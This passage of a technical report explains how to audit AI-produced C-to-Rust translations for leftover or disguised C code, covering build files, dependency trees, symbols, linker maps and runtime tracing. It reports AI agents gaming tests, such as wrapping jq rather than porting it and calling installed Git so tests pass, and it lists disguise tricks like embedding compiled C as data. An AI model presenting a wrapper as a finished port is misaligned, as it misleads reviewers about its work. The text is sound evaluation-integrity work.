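But passing tests do not show how much of a program has been translated. The hybrid version of `tiny` passes with one function in Rust, and it would also have passed with none. If the model runs out of attempts to write a function that compiles, IDEAS outputs the partial translation. Anyone who scores such a result also needs to know how many functions are still in C.

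### Leftover C and leftover unsafe Rust

C2Rust translates the whole program at once, so a pipeline that starts from its output has none of the project's C left after the first step. Later steps improve the unsafe Rust one function at a time.

Vasily Sartakov used this method to port iodine, a program of about 12,500 lines that sends internet traffic through DNS queries. In *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, he describes using an AI agent to rewrite 168 functions in 37 hours of developer time. After each replacement, the program had to compile and carry real traffic for at least 30 seconds.

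Some callers still required C-style function pointers when the function they used was already safe Rust. Sartakov connected the two with temporary adapters whose names ended in `_ffi`. These looked like wrapper functions, but the code on both sides was Rust, and he later removed them.

He tracked progress with two percentages. SAFE% is the share of C-compatible function declarations and exported symbols in C2Rust's output that had been removed, and it reached 95%. RUST% is the same measure for pointer arithmetic and raw memory operations, and it reached 57%. The remaining 198 of the original 463 operations are in iodine's Rust code, mostly where the program exchanges data with the network, so the figure doesn't mean that 43% of iodine is still C.

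The port still depends on the C library, for example on `getopt`, which reads command-line options. `getopt` returns its results in global variables such as `optarg`. Rust programs usually protect shared globals with a lock, but the C library would write to `optarg` without taking the lock. Sartakov concluded that the only sound solution was to replace `getopt` with Rust code, and left that for later.

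*ENCRUST* also starts from C2Rust's output. It gives the model five attempts at each function. If all five fail, it restores the earlier unsafe Rust body and moves on, and an agent that can edit the whole program tries again later. The program can therefore run throughout without any of the project's original C. The final translations of 15 programs and libraries, with about 198,000 lines in total, passed all their tests.

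If SACTOR fails on a function in its first round, that function still exists only in C, whereas a function that ENCRUST failed to improve is already in Rust, though it is as unsafe as the original C.

Old and new code can also conflict when they share memory. If an old function keeps a pointer to a string and a new safe function takes ownership of that string, Rust frees it when the new function ends, and the old function then reads freed memory. ENCRUST therefore prompts the model to copy such data and never take ownership of it. The same problem can occur when the old function is in C.

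### When the task asks for a wrapper

Crustify generates safe Rust bindings for C libraries and leaves all the C in place. *Crustify* presents these bindings as an intermediate step that lets Rust programmers use a library safely until someone translates it. The system's output is structured like a wrapper, which is correct here because the user asked for a binding.

Two of Crustify's four authors, Marius Arvinte and Cory Cornelius of Intel, also wrote Intel's account of IDEAS. Both systems have been used on the Git library libgit2, IDEAS to try to replace its C code and Crustify to build an interface to it. Crustify's code would be a wrapper if someone submitted it as a translation of libgit2.

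With one developer supervising, Crustify covered 41.9% of libgit2's public interface in about 52 hours, for $2,308. For the audio and video library ffmpeg, it covered 42.8% in about 59 hours, for $2,120. These percentages measure how much of each library Rust programs can use through the bindings, and Crustify has translated none of the C in either library.

Its tests also suit this task. They call a C function directly and through the binding, then compare the results. Both calls run the same C, so a match shows that the binding converted the arguments and result correctly for that input. In a port, running the C on both sides would not test the translation.

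Writing good bindings is difficult even though the C code still implements the library. Crustify's reviewing agents found and fixed defects that let Rust code trigger undefined behaviour, eight in the libgit2 bindings and 13 in the ffmpeg bindings.

### Which C may stay

A reviewer who finds linked C should first check what the task was. Codex's wrapper around jq failed because the task was to translate jq. If the task had been to write a Go program that runs jq, the same code would have been a reasonable answer.

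If the task was a translation, the reviewer needs to know whether the translator disclosed the remaining C. IDEAS keeps it in a separate crate, so anyone can find it and see how much is left. A wrapper with disclosed C is still not a port, but the disclosure lets the recipient treat the work as unfinished.

The reviewer should also check whether the amount of C is shrinking. In SACTOR and IDEAS, each accepted function replaces some C with Rust, and a complete translation leaves none of the project's C, whereas wrapping doesn't reduce the C at all. A hybrid build that stops halfway is a partial port, and describing it as finished would be as misleading as describing a wrapper as a port.

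"None" has to mean none of the code that the translator was asked to replace, because most programs also call someone else's C. For TRACTOR, for example, Okhravi and colleagues expect translated programs to call libc, the C standard library, through foreign-function calls unless the translator uses a Rust library instead or translates the libc functions as well. A translated JSON parser may therefore call libc's `printf`, but it may not leave the parsing to the original C parser.

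Even when a translation is allowed to call libc, not every such call is good Rust. Okhravi and colleagues expect most libc functions to have natural Rust counterparts. They would rate C2Rust's greeting program, which still calls `printf`, poorly on readability, syntax and types.

Other projects make different choices about which C calls to keep. In CRUST-Bench's prompts, Khatry and colleagues ban all foreign-function calls. Sartakov's rules for iodine require Rust replacements for C's string and memory functions, such as `strlen` and `malloc`, but allow calls to C where the program has to interact with it. Hong and Ryu's *Forcrat* (2025) replaces libc's I/O functions in code translated by C2Rust with functions from Rust's standard library, which report errors directly in their return values.

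Whoever sets the task should therefore list the C libraries that may stay. The right list depends on the task. A port of iodine could reasonably keep calling zlib to compress data, but a port of zlib could not.

### Tests that run the C by mistake

A hybrid test is useful only if it runs the Rust version of the function, but it can easily run the C version instead. Suppose the Rust `atoi` is in a shared library and the rebuilt C program still contains its own. On Linux, the linker normally uses the program's own definition and reports no error. `main` then calls the C function, the tests pass, and the translator accepts Rust code that never ran.

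Deleting the C definition may not be enough, because libc also has a function called `atoi`. If the Rust compiler mangled the translated function's name, the linker would use libc's version, and the tests would probably still pass. Most functions don't share a name with a libc function, so a wrong name usually stops the build. Zhou and colleagues list mismatched function names among the causes of SACTOR's failures, but they don't report any tests running the C code by mistake.

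The tests may also never call the function. Zhou and colleagues used SACTOR on libogg, a multimedia library with 77 functions, and counted all 77 as successful in the first round. But the library's tests call only 75.3% of its functions, so about 19 never run. A translation of one of those 19 could pass as long as it compiled, even if it behaved incorrectly.

SACTOR already has most of what it needs to detect both problems. Its macro logs every call to the new Rust function, but SACTOR reads the log only when a test fails. If it also required at least one logged call when the tests passed, it would reject a function that never ran.

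The tests IDEAS can generate need similar care. An agent runs the original C, records its results and writes tests that expect them. It puts these tests in the `-sys` crate, where they pass before any translation has started, so a pass counts as evidence for a Rust function only if that function has replaced the C.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) tested the published output of eleven translators and found that even a test that runs the Rust can fail to check it. In SACTOR's translation of a program called Holdem-Odds, one function was a stub that returned true for every card. The test printed that it had failed but ended with exit code 0, which means success, and SACTOR looked only at the exit code. Another translator, VERT, recorded 90 passes from a tool that was supposed to compare the Rust with a copy of the C, but the tool didn't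 reach the comparison in any of them.

Breaking the Rust function on purpose and checking that the tests then fail would expose both of these mistakes, as well as the separate mistake of running the C instead of the Rust. The tester can do this before trusting a pass. Of the 34 translators Hassnain surveyed, only one came with a report of testing its check on translations known to be wrong.

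## Auditing source files, dependencies and the build

A reviewer often receives only the finished translation, with no record of how the translator made it. Leftover C can show up in the submission's files, manifests and build, which the reviewer can check before examining the compiled binary. For example, the library `tiny` has two Rust versions, a wrapper and a port. The wrapper consists of `Cargo.toml`, `build.rs`, `src/lib.rs` and `src/tiny.c`, while the port has only `Cargo.toml` and `src/lib.rs`.

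### Files in the submission

A search for files ending in `.c` or `.h` finds `tiny.c` in the wrapper and nothing in the port. Anyone can rename a file, so the reviewer should also check each file's first bytes. On Linux, executables and shared libraries start with the byte 7F and the letters "ELF", and static archives start with `!<arch>`. The reviewer can therefore still recognise a prebuilt `libtiny.a` if the translator renames it `table.dat`.

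Part of this work can be done with cargo-deny, a tool that checks a Rust project against a list of rules. According to Embark Studios' *The [bans] section*, it reads file headers to find native executables, and the `include-archives` setting makes it count archives and object files too. By default it skips the project's own crates, on the assumption that users trust their own code, so someone reviewing another person's translation also needs to turn on `include-workspace`.

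This scan is meant for crates that run code at compile time, such as those with a build script. A submission that launches a bundled copy of the C program may not have a build script, so the reviewer still needs an ordinary file search. Neither method reliably finds an executable that the translator has compressed or disguised.

A file search also flags genuine ports. Henriksson's *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics* describes using coding agents to translate biology software to Rust. Of about 40 attempts, 35 produced packages ready for early users. His lab, Henlab, announced the paper on 16 July 2026 in *Preprint and instructions for Rust translation now out!*

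The first step in Henriksson's instructions is to copy the original repository into a subdirectory of the new project, where the agent can consult it. A project made this way may contain thousands of lines of C that the port's build never uses.

### The manifest

The wrapper's `Cargo.toml` lists the cc crate as a build dependency, while the port's lists no build dependencies. But cc also compiles assembly, so a genuine port that keeps a hand-written assembly routine may list it too.

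A wrapper doesn't need the `cc` crate, because a build script can run the C compiler directly. For complicated projects, Rust Embedded suggests having the script run the C project's existing build system, such as `make`, and copy the resulting library into place.

The manifest's `build` key can give the build script a different name, so looking for `build.rs` is not enough. The manifest's `links` key declares that a package links to a particular native library, which lets Cargo stop two packages from linking the same one. According to kornel.ski, the key is only informational and doesn't link anything. The wrapper around `tiny.c` works without it.

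If a package has the `links` key, a Cargo configuration file can replace its build script. According to Rust's documentation, the file then supplies the library's name and location, and Cargo neither compiles nor runs the script. A submission could therefore have a harmless `build.rs` and put the real link instruction in `.cargo/config.toml`, where a reviewer could overlook it, so the reviewer should read both files.

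### The dependency tree

A crate with a clean manifest can still depend on a crate that contains C. In Henk's example, `tweetnacl` has no C file or build script of its own, but its dependency, `tweetnacl-sys`, has both. In the earlier example, a second crate, `tiny_core`, likewise held the whole wrapper.

The command `cargo tree` prints a project's direct and indirect dependencies. With the option `-i cc`, it instead starts from the cc crate and prints every package that leads to it. For the wrapper split into two crates, the output would look like this, apart from the version number and paths:

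```
cc v1.2.0
[build-dependencies]
└── tiny_core v0.1.0 (/work/tiny_core)
    └── tiny v0.1.0 (/work/tiny)
```

For the port, Cargo reports that it can't find a package named cc. By default, the command covers only the platform it runs on, so a reviewer needs to add `--target all` to include dependencies for other platforms. According to *cargo-tree(1)*, the tree may not match exactly what Cargo builds.

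To find build scripts that don't use cc, the reviewer can run `cargo metadata`, which prints the same information in machine-readable form. It lists each build script as a target of kind `custom-build` and gives each package's `links` value. The `source` field shows where a package came from and is empty for packages stored on the local disk, such as `tiny_core`, which the translator probably wrote.

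Many build scripts are harmless, since pure Rust crates also use them, for example to generate Rust code from a specification. A genuine port may also need a crate whose name ends in `-sys`, such as `windows-sys`, which declares functions that are part of Windows. Some crates, such as the compression library `flate2`, can run either Rust or C depending on their feature settings, which `cargo tree -e features` displays.

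A reviewer who checks many submissions can turn these checks into rules for cargo-deny:

```toml
[bans]
deny = [{ crate = "cc" }]

[bans.build]
allow-build-scripts = []
executables = "deny"
include-workspace = true
include-archives = true
```

The empty list means no crate may have a build script. The wrapper breaks this rule and the ban on cc, while the port passes. If the task allows a C library such as zlib, the reviewer can make exceptions for the crate that links it. Embark Studios warns that these checks don't protect against deliberately malicious code.

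### What the build script links

A build script can be long or deliberately confusing, but its instructions to Cargo are short. Cargo saves them in a file named `output` in the build directory. The wrapper's file contains one instruction to link the static library `tiny` and another giving the library's location. The port has no such file because it has no build script.

The command `cargo build --message-format=json` reports the same information for every package in the build. According to Rust's *External tools*, the output includes a message for each build script, with the fields `linked_libs` and `linked_paths`. For the wrapper, `linked_libs` contains `static=tiny`.

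The message has no field for flags that a build script passes directly to the linker with `rustc-link-arg`. A translator could use such a flag to link `libtiny.a` by its full path and leave `linked_libs` empty. The saved `output` file would still show the flag. Rust code can also name a library in a `#[link]` attribute on an extern block. This needs no build script, so the library appears in neither the message nor the `output` file.

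The name of a linked library doesn't show what is in it. A port that does a lot of arithmetic may link `m`, the maths part of the C standard library, but a translator could also compile `tiny.c` into an archive named `m`. To see which C files cc compiled, the reviewer can set the environment variable `CC_ENABLE_DEBUG_OUTPUT`. According to docs.rs, cc then logs every compiler command, and these commands include the file names.

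### Extern blocks and process launches

The wrapper's `src/lib.rs` has an extern block that declares `tiny_checksum` and `tiny_set_label`, and `tiny.c` defines functions with those names. The port has no extern block, but a search for `extern "C"` would still flag its drop-in version, because the exported functions there are also declared with `extern "C"`.

Some genuine ports, such as C2Rust's output, also have real extern blocks. Henriksson's ports of C programs call libc often after the first pass, and he then has an agent rewrite them with a prompt that forbids libc and all other foreign-function calls. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the code for each declared function is in Rust, in a permitted library or only in the original C.

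A text search can also miss extern blocks. In Henk's `tweetnacl-sys`, bindgen generates the block during the build and saves it outside the source files, so `src/lib.rs` has only a line that includes the result. `cargo expand` prints the code with the generated part filled in.

Another tool, cargo-geiger, counts unsafe code in a crate and all its dependencies. Each entry in its report has two numbers, one for the unsafe code that the build uses and one for all the unsafe code in the crate. The report would show unsafe code in `tiny_core` even though the main crate forbids it. But the tool misses unsafe code inside macros and probably misses code that build scripts generate, such as Henk's extern block.

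cargo-geiger doesn't analyse C. Its documentation, *cargo geiger*, describes the tool's counts of unsafe Rust as statistics to help an auditor and says they can't show whether the code is insecure.

To find wrappers that run the C without linking it, the reviewer can search the Rust for `Command::new`, which starts another program, and `dlopen`, which loads a library at run time. Genuine ports use these too. For example, a port of a version-control program has to open the user's text editor for commit messages. So the reviewer needs to see which program the code starts, which can be hard if the code assembles the name at run time.

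An agent can help read a large submission, but it may skip parts. Henriksson found that agents struggled to find every problem in a large codebase unless they worked through it systematically. He had them keep a checklist on which every file had to pass two audits in a row, but tests on real data still revealed errors afterwards. He was looking for translation mistakes, which may be harder to spot than calls to the original C.

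### Rebuilding without the C

A reviewer can also find out by experiment whether a submission needs the C. The procedure has four steps:

1. Download the dependencies that the submission's lock file lists, then disconnect the machine from the network.
2. Delete the original C source and every archive and executable in the submission, and make sure that the machine has no other copy of the original program or library.
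3. Disable the C compiler.
4. Build with `cargo build --frozen`, then run the output tests on the same machine.

The `--frozen` option stops Cargo from using the network or changing the lock file, but a build script could still download files itself, so the whole machine has to be offline.

Rust normally links through the C compiler's command, so deleting that command to disable the compiler would also break the port. With GCC, the reviewer can delete only `cc1`, the component that compiles C, and the `gcc` command can still link.

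Setting the environment variable `CC_FORCE_DISABLE` is easier but less thorough. It makes the cc crate return an error instead of running any command, but according to docs.rs, a build script can still get the compiler's command from cc and run it directly.

The wrapper fails to build because its script needs `tiny.c` and a compiler. The port builds and still returns `0x024D0127` for the input "abc". If a wrapper instead launches the C program or loads its library at run time, it builds normally and fails only when the tests run.

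The submission's score should also come from this build. Otherwise, a translator could submit a poor port along with the C and have the build script use the C whenever it finds a compiler. The crate would still build without the C, but its test score would come from a version that used it.

Some honest ports fail this test. A port that uses zlib may need a C compiler to build the library, though the reviewer can avoid this by installing zlib in advance if the task allows it. Another port may have a build script that compiles the original C only for comparison tests. Cargo runs the script during every build, so the port fails just as a wrapper would until someone removes the script.

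The rebuild misses compiled C that the reviewer did not recognise and delete. A translator could write the bytes of the C library into a Rust file as a list of numbers, or compile `tiny.c` to assembly code and paste the text into Rust's `global_asm!` macro. In both cases, the rebuild would work without a C compiler. Building and testing on a machine with a different type of processor would catch both, unless the submission also includes a version for that processor.

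### Changing a constant in the C

Instead of removing the C, the reviewer can change it and see whether the submission's output changes. In `tiny.c`, the first sum of the checksum starts at 1. If the reviewer changes this to 2, the C computes the following sums for "abc":

| After byte | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 0 |
| a (97) | 99 | 99 |
| b (98) | 197 | 296 |
| c (99) | 296 | 592 |

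In hexadecimal, 592 is `0x250` and 296 is `0x128`. After a rebuild, the wrapper returns `0x02500128`, but the port still returns `0x024D0127` because its starting value is in `src/lib.rs`.

This change affects the output for every input. For an input of n bytes, it raises the first sum by 1 and the second by n, both modulo 65521. Other changes can leave some outputs the same. For example, changing the modulus from 65521 to 65519 doesn't affect the result for "abc" because the sums never get that high. The reviewer should therefore run the changed C on its own first and confirm that its output differs from the original's.

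The wrapper must also recompile the C, so its build script tells Cargo to rerun the script whenever `tiny.c` changes. If the script named only `build.rs`, Cargo would reuse the old archive, and the wrapper would return `0x024D0127`, as a port would. Cargo detects changes from a file's modification time, so an edit that keeps the old time has the same effect. Deleting the build directory before each build prevents both problems.

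A submission may use a different copy of the C from the one that the reviewer changed. Searching for an unusual number such as 65521 can find copies of the source under other names. For compiled copies, the reviewer can build a new library or program from the changed source and put it in place of the old one. The table shows how each way of including the C responds to the two controlled builds:

| How the submission includes the C | Rebuild without the C | Changed constant |
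|---|---|---|
| C source and a build script | Build fails | Output changes |
| Prebuilt archive | Build fails if the reviewer deleted the archive | No change unless the reviewer replaces the archive |
| Copy installed on the system | Build fails if the machine lacks the library | No change unless the reviewer installs a changed library |
| Third-party crate that contains the C | Build fails if the crate has to compile C | Output changes if the reviewer also edits the crate's C |
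| Library loaded at run time | Builds, but tests fail if the library is missing | No change unless the reviewer replaces the library |
| Child process | Builds, but tests fail if the program is missing | No change unless the reviewer replaces the program |
| Compiled C disguised as data or assembly code | Builds and passes the tests | No change |

The changed constant can also produce a false alarm. If a port's build script reads the starting value from the C source and writes it into a Rust file, the port will return `0x02500128` even though Rust does all the arithmetic.

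To rule this out, the reviewer can change a step of the calculation instead of a value. Swapping the two lines of `adler_step` makes the C code add the old first sum to the second, so the result for "abc" becomes `0x01270127`. A port that takes only its constants from the C code would still return `0x024D0127`.

Each change tests only the code it affects. Changing the checksum's starting value, for example, does not test `tiny_set_label`. In a hybrid build, the reviewer can change one C function at a time. If the change affects the output, that function still runs in C.

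The reviewer can run the same experiment on the Rust code by changing the port's starting value to 2. The port then returns `0x02500128`, which shows that the Rust code computes the checksum. A wrapper padded with unused Rust functions would still return `0x024D0127` after the same change.

### Comparing call graphs

Comparing the source code can also provide evidence that the Rust implements the program's behavior itself instead of calling the original C. Henriksson built a tool for this called CCC (code complexity comparator). His agents had replaced algorithms with simpler ones, called the wrong function when several were similar, and added helper functions that made later changes difficult. Stricter prompts did not solve these problems, so he wanted a conventional program to check the structure of each translation.

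CCC compares the call graphs of the original and the translation, which show which functions call which others. It also compares each pair of functions by their types, numbers, text strings, logical expressions and cyclomatic complexity. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which for simple code is one plus the number of branches and loops.

CCC relies on a file that pairs each original function with its Rust version. An agent can write the file, or CCC can generate a first guess. Henriksson makes the pairing easier by prompting for one Rust function per original function and no extra helpers.

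He built CCC to find mistakes in translations and doesn't report using it to detect wrappers. But the properties it compares should differ sharply between a wrapper and the C it wraps. Worked out by hand, the cyclomatic complexities for `tiny` are:

| C function | In the C | In the port | In the wrapper's Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| `adler_step` | 1 | 1 | No matching function |
| `tiny_checksum` | 2 | 2 | 1 |
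| `tiny_set_label` | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the C and the port, the checksum function calls `adler_step` in a loop, and `adler_step` uses the number 65521 twice. The wrapper's Rust has no loop and no 65521, and its checksum function calls only the C function it declares. A wrapper for a larger library would lack most of the original's internal functions.

The label function shows how the comparison can wrongly flag a port. The C version copies characters in a loop, while the port calls a Rust standard library function, so the port's complexity is as low as the wrapper's. Skilled Rust programmers make many changes like this and may also merge or split functions, so the comparison works best on translations that stay close to the C's structure.

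It also has trouble with C macros, which CCC does not handle, and with programs that generate much of their own code. Henriksson twice tried and failed to translate BLAST, a widely used program for comparing genetic sequences, and blamed its heavy use of generated code. Even on suitable programs, his tools missed some translation errors.

A wrapper padded with an unused port would have all the expected Rust functions, so the reviewer should follow the call graph from the public functions to see whether it reaches them. A translator could defeat this check by having `checksum` run the Rust version, discard its result and return the answer from C. The call graph and the complexities would then look much like a port's, but changing the starting value in `tiny.c` would still change the output.

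## Auditing symbols in the linked binary

File and dependency checks cover what goes into a build. A reviewer can also examine the compiled library or program, where many functions still have names. The drop-in versions of `tiny` make a good test because the wrapper and the port export the same two functions and return the same checksum for "abc". The listings below are shortened illustrations, not output from a real run.

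### Defined and undefined symbols

The command `nm` prints a compiled file's symbols with a letter for each. According to the Linux manual page *nm(1)*, `T` or `t` marks a symbol in the text section, which holds machine code, and `U` marks an undefined symbol, one that the file uses but another file must supply. A capital `T` means that other files can see the symbol. With the option `-C`, `nm` also converts mangled Rust names to a readable form. For the wrapper, it might print:

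```
0000000000007a40 t adler_step
0000000000007ac0 t original_checksum
0000000000007b60 t original_set_label
                 U strlen@GLIBC_2.2.5
00000000000079c0 T tiny_checksum
0000000000007a00 T tiny_set_label
```

And for the port with a safe core:

```
                 U strlen@GLIBC_2.2.5
0000000000007d20 t tiny::adler_step
0000000000007c10 t tiny::checksum
0000000000007c90 t tiny::set_label
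0000000000007b40 T tiny_checksum
0000000000007bb0 T tiny_set_label
```

The first three functions in the wrapper are compiled C. The wrapper's build script renamed the two public ones but not `adler_step`, which didn't need renaming. The port has a helper of the same name, but Rust's compiler mangled that name, and the readable form of the mangled name includes the crate's name. Both libraries also use `strlen`, the C standard library function that returns a string's length.

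`nm -D` lists only the symbols that the operating system uses when it loads a library. For both the wrapper and the port, those are `tiny_checksum`, `tiny_set_label` and functions from system libraries, so the reviewer needs the full symbol table to tell them apart.

Another command, `readelf -d`, lists the shared libraries that a file needs when it starts. Both versions of `tiny` need the C standard library and a compiler support library. A wrapper that calls the installed copy of zlib would have one more entry:

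```
(NEEDED)  Shared library: [libz.so.1]
(NEEDED)  Shared library: [libgcc_s.so.1]
(NEEDED)  Shared library: [libc.so.6]
```

This list can also reveal a library that the linker copied into the file. The compression library snappy is written in C++, and the build script in Rust's guide to foreign functions links the C++ standard library separately. The list may therefore include `libstdc++.so.6` even though it doesn't include snappy. In a submission supposed to be all Rust, that entry is a reason to look for C++ code.

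### The set rule

The comparison of `adler_step` works for any library. F is the set of functions defined in the original C, P is the set of public names that a drop-in library must export, and S is the set of functions defined in the submission. The suspicious functions are

L = (F ∖ P) ∩ S.

That is, the reviewer takes the original's functions, removes the public ones and looks for the rest in the submission.

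| Set | Wrapper | Port |
|---|---|---|
| F | `adler_step`, `tiny_checksum`, `tiny_set_label` | The same |
| P | `tiny_checksum`, `tiny_set_label` | The same |
| F ∖ P | `adler_step` | `adler_step` |
| L | `adler_step` | Empty |

To get F, the reviewer compiles `tiny.c` and runs `nm` on the object file. The comparison must use whole names, because a search for the text "adler_step" would also find `tiny::adler_step` in the port.

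P should come from the library's header file or documentation. Compiling `tiny.c` into a shared library with the usual settings exports all three functions, because `adler_step` is not marked `static`. A reviewer who took P from those exports would have no functions left to search for.

The same ambiguity can cause the rule to flag a port, for example when a cautious translator exports a Rust version of `adler_step` under its C name. Programs are simpler because translators may change any function as long as the program behaves the same, so only `main` belongs in P.

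The rule also works for global variables, such as a large table of constants. `nm` marks read-only data with `R` or `r`.

### Why matching public names prove nothing

A drop-in library has to have the right public names, whatever code is behind them.

ACTOR's prompt for libraries requires `no_mangle` on every public function. Schesch and Ernst also tried translating 149 TRACTOR libraries with their prompt for programs, which has no instructions about exports, and only four passed. The agent wrote ordinary Rust that compiled, but C code could not call the resulting libraries. A library therefore needs correct public names to pass the tests, and a wrapper can provide them as easily as a port can.

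*How to expose extern function like a proxy*, a question on Rust's user forum, shows the same thing in ordinary engineering. A programmer had declared `LZ4_versionNumber`, a function from the C compression library LZ4, in a Rust extern block and wanted the Rust library to export it under the same name. The Rust library's symbol table would then list the right name, although the function would still be C code.

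### Where each function came from

A linker can write a map of everything it put into the finished file. Microchip's documentation for one such linker says that the map shows where it placed object files and symbols. The map also lists every archive member it included, with the symbol that made it necessary. For the wrapper, a map from GNU ld, the traditional Linux linker, might contain:

```
Archive member included to satisfy reference by file (symbol)
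libtiny.a(tiny.o)      tiny.1f2e.rcgu.o (original_checksum)

.text.adler_step       0x7a40  0x7c  libtiny.a(tiny.o)
.text.tiny_checksum    0x79c0  0x31  tiny.1f2e.rcgu.o
```

Object files from Rust's compiler end in `.rcgu.o`. The first entry shows that Rust code called `original_checksum`, so the linker pulled `tiny.o` from `libtiny.a`, the archive built by the cc crate. The next lines show that `adler_step` came from the C object file and `tiny_checksum` from Rust. In the port's map, all of `tiny`'s functions come from files ending in `.rcgu.o`.

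One archive member may need another, which needs a third. MaskRay (2022) traces such a chain from `main.o` through three archives and gives the symbol responsible for each step. A reviewer can use the same method to trace a C file back to the Rust code that brought it in, even when several crates lie between them.

The reviewer can request a map with `cargo rustc -- -C link-arg=-Wl,-Map=tiny.map`. The map's format depends on the linker. LLD, which recent versions of Rust use by default on ordinary 64-bit Linux PCs, omits the list of archive members from its map but can write one with `--why-extract`.

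Debug information provides a second record of origin. Compilers produce it so that a debugger can match machine code to source lines, and it includes the language of each compiled source file. The command `readelf --debug-dump=info` might print this for the wrapper:

```
DW_AT_producer : GNU C11 14.2.0
DW_AT_language : 29 (C11)
DW_AT_name     : src/tiny.c

DW_AT_producer : clang LLVM (rustc version 1.90.0)
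DW_AT_language : 28 (Rust)
DW_AT_name     : src/lib.rs
```

Below each entry, the full output lists the functions compiled from that file, including `adler_step` under `src/tiny.c`.

The value of these records is clearest for a port in the style of C2Rust. C2Rust gives `adler_step` a plain C symbol because the C function is not `static`, so the set rule flags the port just as it flags the wrapper:

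| Drop-in version | `adler_step` in L | Object file | Recorded language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Yes | `libtiny.a(tiny.o)` | C |
| Port in C2Rust's style | Yes | Ends in `.rcgu.o` | Rust |
| Port with a safe core | No | Ends in `.rcgu.o` | Rust |

Programmers can choose a function's name in either language. The object file and the recorded language come from the compiler and linker, so they are better evidence of whether the code is C or Rust. They also help when a build mixes the two. Intel's IDEAS temporarily gives each translated function its old C symbol, so L would not shrink as the translation progressed, but the map would show each function move from C to Rust.

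The reviewer can also apply a stricter rule that checks origin instead of names. They list the object files and libraries allowed in the build, and ask for an explanation of anything else in the map. This would find `tiny.o` even if none of its functions had kept their names.

### False alarms

Faithful ports often keep the original's function names on purpose. Henriksson's prompt, for example, asks for names to be converted systematically to Rust's lower-case style, so a C function already in that style, such as `adler_step`, would keep its exact name. Rust's name mangling normally prevents an audit from mistaking such a function for C, as it does in the port with a safe core, but not when the translated modules call each other through plain C symbols. ACTOR's output calls `thash`, from SPHINCS+, this way. If the module that defines `thash` is also in Rust, the name would still appear in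 the binary as if it were C.

Calls to the C standard library are even more common. GitHub co-founder Scott Chacon used agents to rewrite Git in Rust. He reports in *Grit* that the result passes 41,715 of the 42,001 tests in Git's own test suite and that nearly all of its code is safe Rust. One module still calls C for dates and times because he found no Rust equivalent of `localtime_r`, `strftime` and `mktime` that respects the user's time-zone setting. These names would appear as undefined symbols, but they would not be evidence that Grit runs Git's C code.

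Even a program with no extern blocks of its own uses some C names. The Rust compiler checks for functions that a programmer defines under names Rust's standard library expects, such as `strlen`. If the original C included its own `strlen`, as some programs for small devices do, F would contain that name. The name would also be in S if the linker had copied the C standard library into the submission instead of leaving it as a shared library.

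Some of the support code shipped with the Rust compiler is compiled from C, so a port's map can list C object files that did not come from the translator. To identify them, the reviewer can build a trivial Rust library with the same settings and see which C files appear in its map. Those files need no further explanation, as long as they come from the compiler's installation rather than the submission.

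Permitted C libraries can cause confusion if the original project bundles one. For example, if a C program includes zlib's source code and the task allows the port to link zlib, compiling the whole C project would put zlib's functions in F, and they would reappear in the port. The reviewer should leave permitted libraries out of F and then check in the map that their functions in the port came from the permitted library.

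### When names disappear

An empty L does not prove that a submission is a port. If `adler_step` had been declared `static` in `tiny.c`, the compiler might not have recorded its name in the symbol table. In an optimised build, the compiler may inline the function, copying its instructions into `original_checksum` instead of generating a call. The linker can then drop the unused separate copy.

Link-time optimisation lets the compiler rearrange code from different files during linking. Functions from several files may be merged, and the linker map may list them all under one temporary object file. Stripping a file removes its debug information and most of its symbols, usually to make it smaller. A stripped drop-in library keeps its two public names because other programs need them, but a wrapper and a port both have those names, so they don't show which one the library is.

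All of this is normal in software prepared for release, so missing names aren't evidence of cheating either. The grader can address the missing names by building the submission from source and keeping the records that a released binary lacks. TRACTOR's Test Runner already builds both the C projects and their Rust translations, so it could produce F and S for every library.

For the audit, the grader should turn off optimisation and link-time optimisation, keep symbols and debug information, and request a linker map. A plain `cargo build` uses nearly all of these settings, and the cc crate normally follows them when it compiles C. A manifest can change them, but the grader can override the manifest with environment variables such as `CARGO_PROFILE_DEV_STRIP`.

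Some of the lost names survive elsewhere. Debug information can record which functions the compiler inlined and where. GNU ld's map lists discarded sections, as MaskRay notes, so a separate copy of `adler_step` that the linker dropped could appear there.

The audit build may behave differently from an optimised one. Okhravi and colleagues note that Rust includes some arithmetic checks only in debug builds, so a port could stop with an overflow error in a debug build but not in a release build. The grader can turn these checks off or produce a map and debug information for the optimised build as well. The second option has the advantage that the grader audits the same file it scores.

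The grader can't fully control how the C code is built, because a build script can choose its own compiler options and a prebuilt archive may lack debug information or private names. The linker map will still list the archive if the linker used it. The translator should have to explain any prebuilt archive in a translation anyway.

### Observing the program while it runs

A symbol table describes one file, so it can't include functions in a library that the program loads later or in another program that it starts. The set rule would find nothing in a Rust program that launches the original, because S contains only the launcher's symbols. To catch both cases, the reviewer has to run the submission and record which files it opens and which programs it starts.

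On Linux, `strace` records a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. The command `strace -f -e trace=execve,openat ./translated abc` limits the record to launched programs and opened files, and `-f` includes any child processes. For a wrapper that launches the original, it might print:

```
execve("./translated", ["./translated", "abc"], ...) = 0
openat(AT_FDCWD, "/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/libc.so.6", ...) = 3
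[pid 4121] execve("./original", ["./original", "abc"], ...) = 0
```

The first line records the start of the submission. The last line shows the submission launching the C program with the same argument. If the submission instead loaded the C library at run time, the record would show it opening `libtiny.so`.

The record also includes ordinary shared libraries, so the reviewer should compare it with the list from `readelf`. A library in the record but not on the list is either a dependency of a listed library or one that the program loaded while running. Some libraries loaded this way are harmless, such as those the C standard library may load to look up a user or a network address.

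A program may also need to launch other programs. Chacon mentions that GitButler and Jujutsu, two version-control tools, start Git whenever they send or fetch data. The reviewer can run the original C on the same inputs and compare the two records. A port should open a text editor if the original does, but if only the translation launches a program, the reviewer needs to find out what that program does.

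Early in Chacon's own project, his agents made tests pass by writing functions that called the installed Git. He became suspicious when too many tests passed too quickly, but the agents did this a couple of times before he had instructions that stopped it. A record of launched processes would have shown `git` starting on the first test.

A record covers only what happened during the recorded run, and a program might launch the original for some inputs and not others. The scored run is therefore the best one to record, since any delegation that earned points must have happened then. TRACTOR's evaluators already run Falco during their tests, so they might need only an extra rule to detect delegation.

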